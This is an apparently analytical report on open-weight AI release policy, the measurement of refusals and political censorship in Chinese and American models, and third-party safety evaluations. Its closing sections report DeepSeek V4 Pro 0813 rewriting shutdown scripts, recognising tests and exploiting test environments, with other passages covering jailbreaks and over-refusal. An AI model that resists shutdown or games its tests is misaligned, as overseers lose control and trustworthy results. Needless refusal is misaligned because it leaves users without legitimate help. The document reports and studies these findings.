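DeepSeek could publish the level, the reference models and the size of the gap between them without revealing anything dangerous. Developers have good reason to withhold other parts of a red-line analysis, such as a detailed account of how a model could help with a nerve agent, because those details would help an attacker.

The policy also covers models that DeepSeek only partly withholds. If a model's weights are never published, it may not have a model card, and the public may never learn that the committee refused to release them. A record of refusals, even without technical details, would show that the rules sometimes prevent a release.

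Cheng reports that, as a further safeguard in the policy, the licence and acceptable use terms are supposed to cover the harms in all four areas. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which forbids no uses. To comply, DeepSeek would need a different licence. Otherwise it would have the same problem as Alibaba with Qwen.

After a release, DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about its models and accept complaints at a published contact address. It can apply what it learns only to later models.

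### Marginal risk and the moving reference point

DeepSeek's levels are based on marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may not protect anyone. An example with invented scores on a hacking test shows how this works in DeepSeek's scheme.

| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | DeepSeek's candidate | Level |
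|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek tests its candidate | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| A rival then publishes weights | 72 | 80 | 70 | L1 |

The candidate scores 70, which is above the best open-weight model and below the frontier, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 72, the candidate needs only the ordinary assessment, even though it could help an attacker just as much as before.

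A candidate's level can also change because the frontier moves. A candidate that scored 82 would be L3 in the table above. If a closed developer then launched a model that scored 85, the candidate would drop to L2, even though nobody could download the new model. This drop is harder to justify than the change from L2 to L1. A hosted model with monitoring and account checks does not give attackers the same opportunities as a downloadable copy, so its launch does little to reduce the marginal risk of publishing weights.

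Supporters of a moving reference can point to the drawbacks of a fixed one. Once the 72-point model is available, attackers don't need DeepSeek's 70-point model, so the people harmed by withholding it are the hospitals, researchers and small companies that would have preferred it. Defenders have also already had to start preparing for the stronger model. Comparing two models is easier than judging one in absolute terms, because DeepSeek can run both on the same tasks but can't run an experiment to find out what score leads to a disaster.

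A relative rule also directs attention to the right releases. DeepSeek examines L2 and L3 models more closely, and only these can raise the highest open-weight score in their area, because an L1 model is below that score by definition.

The main objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 60 and that developers release four more in turn, scoring 64, 68, 72 and 76. Each is L2 against a frontier of 80 and adds only four points to what attackers could already get, but together they add 16. DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this, since it records the cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one, but outsiders would have to trust that the committee takes the cumulative contribution into account.

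Relative rules also give the least careful developer some influence over what others publish. Suppose that DeepSeek's red line corresponds to a score of 74, and that a company with no safety policy publishes a model scoring 76. A DeepSeek candidate scoring 75 is now L1, so its level no longer triggers a red-line analysis even though it is beyond the red line. DeepSeek could still stop it under the general rule against unacceptable risk, but only if the ordinary assessment detected the problem. Developers would also have a reason to wait, because the first company to publish faces stricter checks than those that follow.

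Scores also leave out much of what matters to an attacker, including a model's price, the hardware it needs and how easily people can retrain it. A 70-point model that runs on a laptop could add more risk than a 72-point model that needs a data centre, but DeepSeek's comparison would place the laptop model at L1.

Small differences in scores may also be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a real example, although Moonshot has its own rules. On Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored between Kimi's unfiltered and released versions. If V4.1-Flash were the strongest open-weight model on that test, the unfiltered version would be at least L2 and the released one L1, although they may have been only two tasks apart. A difference that small is weak grounds for deciding whether a committee has to review a model.

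On balance, a moving reference is a sensible way to decide how closely to examine a model but a poor way to decide whether to release it. At L2 and L3, DeepSeek comes close to using it only to decide how closely to examine a model, because the comparison triggers an analysis against red lines. DeepSeek could fix most of the weakness at L1 by applying the same red lines there and keeping a candidate at the level it received when testing began.

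### Weights in other developers' frameworks

American developers wrote release conditions earlier than DeepSeek did, mostly without separate levels for publishing weights. They define dangerous abilities and require safeguards for any model that has them. If a model needs account checks and monitoring to be safe, the developer cannot publish its weights under these conditions, because neither safeguard can accompany a download.

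The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe what a model could help someone do, so a rival's release does not change a model's level. Under the April 2025 version, however, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. DeepSeek's levels, by contrast, adjust automatically, with no announcement. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The company publishes test results with its major releases, as it did for gpt-oss.

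Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relied more on comparison with other models. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning one that would be impossible without the model. It would withhold a model that gave significant help towards such an attack without making it possible. The word "uniquely" makes this partly a test of marginal risk, because a model no longer meets that description once another model can do the same. Meta's leadership decided on releases, and Özcan and colleagues pointed out that the framework contained no promise to publish the assessments. DeepSeek did better on that point by promising a statement in each model card.

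Google and Amazon put more emphasis on fixed capability thresholds. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which since September 2025 have included harmful manipulation, a risk that DeepSeek also covers but OpenAI's 2025 framework does not track. Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets similar thresholds but measures a model's help with weapons against publicly available research and tools. As public tools improve, a model therefore has to offer more help to count as dangerous, even if the threshold's wording stays the same.

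Mistral's announcements for Large 4 contrast most clearly with all of these, because the company attached no consequence to the model's hacking scores. Mistral advertised a record score on one hacking test, which would have been a reason to consider L3 under DeepSeek's rules.

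## Refusal behaviour: what is reported and what is measured

Under the release rules that DeepSeek posted in December, a model could pass a safety test by refusing to answer the questions. How reassuring such a pass is depends on how the testers count refusals. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines to answer. A model can err by answering a harmful request or by declining a harmless one. Researchers call the second error over-refusal.

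An invented example shows why one rate is misleading without the other. Three models each receive 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 (95%) | 8 (4%) | 49.5% |
| B | 196 (98%) | 60 (30%) | 64.0% |
| C | 100 (50%) | 98 (49%) | 49.5% |

B refused six more harmful requests than A, but also 52 more harmless ones. If the developers published only the refusal rate for harmful requests, B would look safest, and readers would not see how many harmless requests it refused. Publishing only the overall refusal rate would be no better, because A and C both refused 49.5% of all requests, even though A distinguished harmful from harmless requests well and C barely did.

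Over-refusal matters more in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. If ten of every 10,000 requests were harmful, B would decline about 3,000 harmless requests and A about 400. B would stop 0.3 more harmful requests than A on average.

### What a refusal figure depends on

Whether a model appears to refuse harmful requests can depend on which requests are tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used two sets of hacking requests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten that asked it to build a working exploit for a known flaw without stating a malicious purpose. A developer could truthfully publish either result alone, and readers would get opposite impressions of the model.

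Measured refusal rates also depend on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a refusal. Some answers neither refuse nor help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models often deflected political requests by pointing the user to official channels or hedging heavily. These deflections made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A grader that checks only for explicit refusals would count them all as answers, so the language of the test affects both how often a model refuses and how easy its refusals are to detect.

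A system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, can also change the answers. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) found that models generally gave answers less favourable to China when the system prompt placed them in a US company.

Finally, reports of refusal rates should name the model and say whether testers used downloaded weights or a hosted service, because a hosted service may add its own content filter. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The refusals came from DeepSeek's content filter, which is not released with the weights. Moonshot's own service also blocked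 questions to Kimi K2.6, including six about Nintendo that had no apparent political content. Such blocks were rare.

### China's refusal test

China's official standard for generative AI services sets a figure for both kinds of error. It began as TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. That document already included a bank of questions for testing refusals, according to the contents list in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

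| What the test covers | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 on each listed subject | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Safety of generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |

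The two refusal rates appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

Requiring both rates is a strength. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question about China. However, a company that prepares its own assessment also writes the questions and decides which ones the model should refuse, so two companies could both report 96% after very different tests.

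The 17 risks in the refusal test cover both political and safety concerns. Eight come under "socialist core values": subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. A single percentage covers all 17, so a reader can't separate refusals to criticise the government from refusals to insult a minority or help a terrorist.

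None of the standard's 31 risks mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. A question about making a nerve agent could go under terrorism or violence, but nothing requires the question bank to contain one. Suppose a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, all of them about weapons. Those 20 make up 4% of the bank, and the pass mark allows the model to answer 5% of the questions it should refuse. The model could answer every weapons question, refuse all the others and pass with a 96% refusal rate. A proportionate sample of 300 would contain 12 weapons questions, and the model could answer up to 15 and still pass.

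Models can also pass without being designed for the Chinese market. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 Chinese-language questions, based mainly on a question set built for China's rules. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold for compliant answers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%, while Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, scored 73.2%. An early Mistral model scored unusually low, which Cui and colleagues suggest may be because it came out before the standard.

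Chinese and foreign models differed most on constitutional questions and socialist core values, and scored similarly on commercial violations. A pass therefore seems to reflect general caution as well as compliance with Chinese political rules. Three language models judged the answers. Their majority verdict matched that of legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249 answers, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

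The standard may also affect published weights. It measures the safety of generated content on the model's direct output, before any further processing. This gives a company a reason to train the model to avoid forbidden subjects instead of relying on a filter. If the company then releases the weights, they retain the effects of that training.

### What developers publish with their weights

The refusal evidence from the releases discussed so far varies a good deal, even between developers in the same country.

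| Developer and model | Refusal evidence from the developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Jailbreak tests; refusals before and after OpenAI retrained the model | The retraining covered only biology and hacking |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Strong safeguards in the categories measured | No figures in the launch announcement |
| Mistral, Large 4 | 96.6% of malicious requests refused, on three public test sets | Hacking only |
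| DeepSeek, R1 | Safety benchmarks with and without DeepSeek's filters | Published eight months after the weights |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | None, according to CAISI | No safeguard results to check |

OpenAI's evidence is the most relevant to open weights, because people who download a model can remove its refusals.

Mistral's figure would be more useful alongside a refusal rate for legitimate security work. Kimi K3 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Large 4 in Mistral's tests, so a company choosing between them would want to know which is more likely to refuse legitimate requests from its own engineers. Mistral gave only indirect evidence on this, advertising that Large 4 completed tasks that several closed models had refused.

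CAISI supplied results for GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had not. Besides the hacking tests, CAISI asked the model sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly available jailbreaks did not help much, and often made its answers less detailed.

In these tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra filters, while the American models were hosted services with their usual safeguards on. This reflects how people could access each model, but it compares Z.ai's training with the combined effect of American training and filters. Including an American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, would have shown how much of the difference came from the filters, but these tests had none.

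Refusing a dangerous question is different from behaving safely during a long task. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

### Political refusals

Evaluations need to count political refusals, such as declining to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, separately from refusals to help with weapons, because otherwise censorship can be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on benign claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China. Much of its low overall compliance therefore came from avoiding one subject, though it might look like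 resistance to propaganda. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of the China-critical ones, so its refusals reflected a more general caution about politics.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the main peer-reviewed measurement of political refusals. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM (an early model from the company now called Z.ai) 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

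Pan and Xu also measured how often the models gave completely wrong answers. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A wrong answer like this keeps the truth from the user as effectively as a refusal, and the user may not notice the error.

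Training on Chinese text could explain some of the difference, since decades of censorship have removed much from the Chinese internet. But for each model, switching between Chinese and English made less difference than the country of origin did. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply weaker. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause, but they caution that a comparison of existing models can't prove it. The models date from 2023 and 2025, so the rates don't show how current versions behave.

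Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
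| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Since everything else in the request stayed the same, general caution can't explain the difference between settings. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors were more concerned with collective action than with criticism. The models still refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

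Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of requests to assist authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections, with refusals of other harmful requests. The Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse the political requests was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. This does not contradict Pan and Xu, because a well-trained model from any country should refuse to help rig an election but answer a factual question about a dissident.

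Most of the models in this experiment were hosted, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider as refusals, so they could not tell whether a refusal came from the model's weights or the provider's filters. Other evidence indicates that some of the behaviour comes from the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek R1's political avoidance persists across languages and passes to models trained on its outputs, which would not happen if filters were the only cause.

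Newer Chinese models may refuse fewer political questions without answering them more openly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined nine open-weight models and found that answers steered towards an official viewpoint were far more common than refusals. Within the Qwen family, newer models refused less and steered their answers more. Ozerov found the same pattern in October. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did but often endorsed official positions. Among the exceptions, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed sources.

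A better test therefore judges the content of the answers too. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German AI company Aleph Alpha did this on 967 sensitive topics, and that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. However, it is much harder to agree on what counts as balanced than on whether a model refused.

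### The October measurements of Qwen

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports striking figures for Qwen that two companies published in October 2026. Both companies distribute modified versions of Qwen from which they say they have removed the problem they reported, so they have an interest in making the original look bad and their own version look good.

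| Company and test | Original model | Company's modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI: 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3.8-27B | 98 answers censored (86.7%) | 4 censored (3.5%) |
| Hirundo: 500 questions of its own, Qwen3-Coder | 46.6% censored, biased or propagandistic | 4.0% |

Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's published set, which makes them harder to tailor to the result. But it graded the answers with a language model it did not name, and did not say whether anyone checked the grades by hand. Hirundo wrote its own questions and combined censorship, bias and propaganda in one figure, so its 46.6% is not a refusal rate. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either result and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

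The direction of the results is credible, but the exact figures are not yet reliable. In May 2025, SpeechMap, a public research project, found broad censorship of China-critical topics in the previous generation of open Qwen models. The claim that the modified versions are almost free of censorship has less support, and Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models could still show the original political lean.

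Hirundo also reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure software for some clients. When only the client's description changed, 70% of the programs it wrote for a US defence contractor were open to attack, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. If the finding is correct, it would be more worrying than a refusal, because the customer would receive working code with no sign that anything was wrong. But the result comes from one model and one task, and Hirundo chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11. Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone intended the effect.

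### The US evaluation of DeepSeek and what followed

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including gpt-oss. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

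The rates are lower than the ratio suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. It adds that the pattern appeared when the weights were run locally, so DeepSeek's online filter could not have caused it.

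The evaluation was also part of an official effort to promote American AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Independent confirmation is therefore useful, and Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed results on political content are broadly consistent with CAISI's.

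CAISI repeated the political test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It described the result as a measure of censorship, although agreeing with a talking point is not the same as refusing to answer. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a political test.

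### Disclosure and equal treatment

Chinese developers disclose little about political refusals. DeepSeek came closest when it attributed R1's weak score on Chinese factual questions to refusals, but it did not name the subjects. Z.ai published no safeguard results with GLM-5.2. Yet a company that has tested a public chatbot against China's standard should have refusal rates both for questions the chatbot should refuse and for questions it should answer. The standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, but not to publish those rates.

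Evaluators should put the same questions to American and European models, some of which show similar tendencies. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more requests set in China than requests set elsewhere. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus as models with this tendency. Ozerov also put his China questions to Mistral Large 4 and other non-Chinese models, some of which occasionally repeated party narratives.

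However, these tests all use subjects that are sensitive in China, so they can't show whether American or French models avoid subjects that are awkward for their own governments. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a broader test in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions differed in ideology, and the American models differed among themselves on progressive values.

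Their test measured opinions rather than refusals. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is again the closest to an equal test of refusals, because its foreign settings included American cities such as Washington and Atlanta. The American models refused none of those requests, while the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the same requests set in China. This is good evidence that Chinese and American models treat political organising in their own countries differently, but the experiment covered only four models from each country and none from Europe.

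## Tests by governments, non-profits and rivals

Outside researchers produced most of the evidence on political refusals, because developers had published little about them. Governments, non-profits and competing companies have also tested open-weight models for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. These third-party evaluations, designed and run by a body other than the developer, are easier to carry out on open-weight models than on hosted ones. But unless the developer cooperates, the results are usually published after the weights have been released.

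### What testers need from the developer

A company that hosts a model controls how outsiders can test it. The company decides whether to turn off its filters, and it can limit the number of requests and read the test questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes fairly generous terms from one developer. Outside evaluators tested its model before release with the safety filters off, and the developer kept no record of their questions or the answers. The longest period of access was between three and five weeks. Evaluators had a higher request limit than ordinary customers.

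With public weights, testers don't have to negotiate any of this. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking skills, hosted the model itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. AISI also avoided the developers' services when it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. Testers can run the model without any filters, retrain it as an attacker would, and return to exactly the same version a year later. The main obstacle is cost, since GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters and needs far more computing power than a small research group is likely to own.

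This freedom starts when the weights come out, too late to influence the decision to release them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The assessment could help a company decide whether to install GLM-5.2, but Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

Testers who want to report before a release need the developer to give them access and time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with security partners it had vetted. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) notes that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun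 AI, to test Hy4 before its release in November. Both developers chose their testers and set the timetable, and either could have released its model whatever the testers found.

A developer can also release a hosted version before publishing the weights. Anyone with an account can then test the model early, though only within the service's limits. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments published a joint assessment on 23 July.

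### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The decimals in the table come from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

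| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench is the share of available credit it earned, not the share of flaws it exploited. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, or 49%. These completion rates are more relevant than the partial-credit scores to someone who needs a finished attack.

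The assessment measures models' skill, not what the public can get them to do, so the 44-point gap does not show that the American models were more dangerous. The testers used the American models with safeguards switched off, but customers use them with safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite Moonshot's safeguards. An attacker could therefore use nearly all of Kimi K3's skill but might get much less out of a more capable American model.

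Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Only four publicly released closed models had completed this attack in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The average is useful for ranking models, but an attacker may need only one success. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

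The testers called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests and based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. Shen points out that they also did not name the American models behind the 76.2%. Without names and release dates, readers can't convert the gap into months, which they could do with AISI's earlier comparison of open-weight and closed models.

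In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one suite, and kept track of long attacks more reliably. On Irregular's hardest set, open-ended research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing that Irregular could verify. Two groups of testers using different tasks therefore found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest attacks, which makes the ranking more credible. Those limits were reassuring only briefly, because by December AISI had found that Moonshot's updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a leading closed model from June.

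### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the main results. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in ability. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

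The estimate of GLM-5.2's ability is consistent with the government results. CAISI judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and AISI reached the same result on separate hacking tasks. This agreement is useful because SaferAI's unfinished benchmark could not provide a full comparison with Claude Opus 4.7.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but it does not help with everything. In CAISI's tests, it refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious and none that stated no malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the second kind, since tests of hacking skill usually set a technical problem without mentioning a crime. If so, both evaluations show that GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how a request is worded and do little to stop a hacker who words it neutrally.

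A security team protecting its own network would also run into Claude Opus 4.7's many refusals, and SaferAI's result does not show how often the model refuses legitimate work. Closed models' safeguards can also fail. The Next Web reports that the American research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

SaferAI has no competing model to sell, but it has a position on open weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". This position may affect how SaferAI interprets its results, but it matters less for the results themselves, because anyone can run similar tasks on the same weights.

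### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek paid for the most detailed outside assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It appeared in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek launched that version on 13 August. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and seven of resistance to attack.

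Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and, according to Stan, had agreed not to block them. These terms gave Concordia AI more independence than OpenAI's outside reviewers had with gpt-oss, where OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and decided which recommendations to accept.

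A fixed fee does not depend on the result, but an evaluator may still hope that a favourable one will lead to another contract. Concordia AI also has other ties to the companies it tested. It offers consulting, wrote a risk-management framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models, and helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. None of this shows bias, and Concordia AI published findings that reflect badly on its client. But these ties should be listed with the results, as medical journals list their authors' income from drug companies.

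Concordia AI compared the August model with DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | Main findings on V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
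| Chemistry | Knows a good deal, but is behind the strongest models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids persuasion on harmful topics more than before, but less than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; sometimes interferes with its own shutdown |

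In all five areas, the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight one. Under the release rules that DeepSeek posted a week later, such a model is at L1 and needs only an ordinary safety assessment. However, Concordia AI's comparison does not show where the model stood at its launch in mid-August. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after that launch, so in any area where GLM-5.3 was stronger, DeepSeek's model might have ranked higher in mid-August than it did in November.

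The biology result is the most worrying capability finding. In 2025, OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on the model being worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Concordia AI now lists laboratory troubleshooting among the tasks that V4 Pro 0813 may make easier. The two companies' tests can't be compared directly, and Le Monde Informatique notes that the results do not show that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. But developers may not be able to rely on models' poor troubleshooting as a safeguard for much longer.

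### Results with and without guardrails

In tests without guardrails, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases, which prevented the tester's program from turning it off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. People who download the weights get the model without guardrails unless they add their own.

The model also resisted jailbreaks poorly. When Concordia AI used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the model's answers, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to Stan.

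Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was much safer than the April version, and that with guardrails it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This benefits companies that use the model through a well-protected service but does little to reduce the risk from attackers.

The tests without guardrails still don't represent the worst case. Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, through an API. The model kept its safety training because Concordia AI did not fine-tune the weights, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Readers must also trust that the API service ran the published weights unchanged. DeepSeek paid for this assessment and could also have paid for the hardware needed to run such a large model, although a small evaluator could reasonably choose an API because it is much cheaper.

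Concordia AI also cautions that the model may not have behaved naturally. The testers often found signs in the logs that it had recognised a test, especially on the standard benchmarks for resistance to shutdown. The 40% figure may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a puzzle and the shutdown script as an obstacle to get around. The fall from 40% to 12% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, provided the model recognised the tests about equally often with and without guardrails.

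The testers also noticed that the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. This could make a model look more capable than it is, although they found few cases in which it had taken an exact shortcut.

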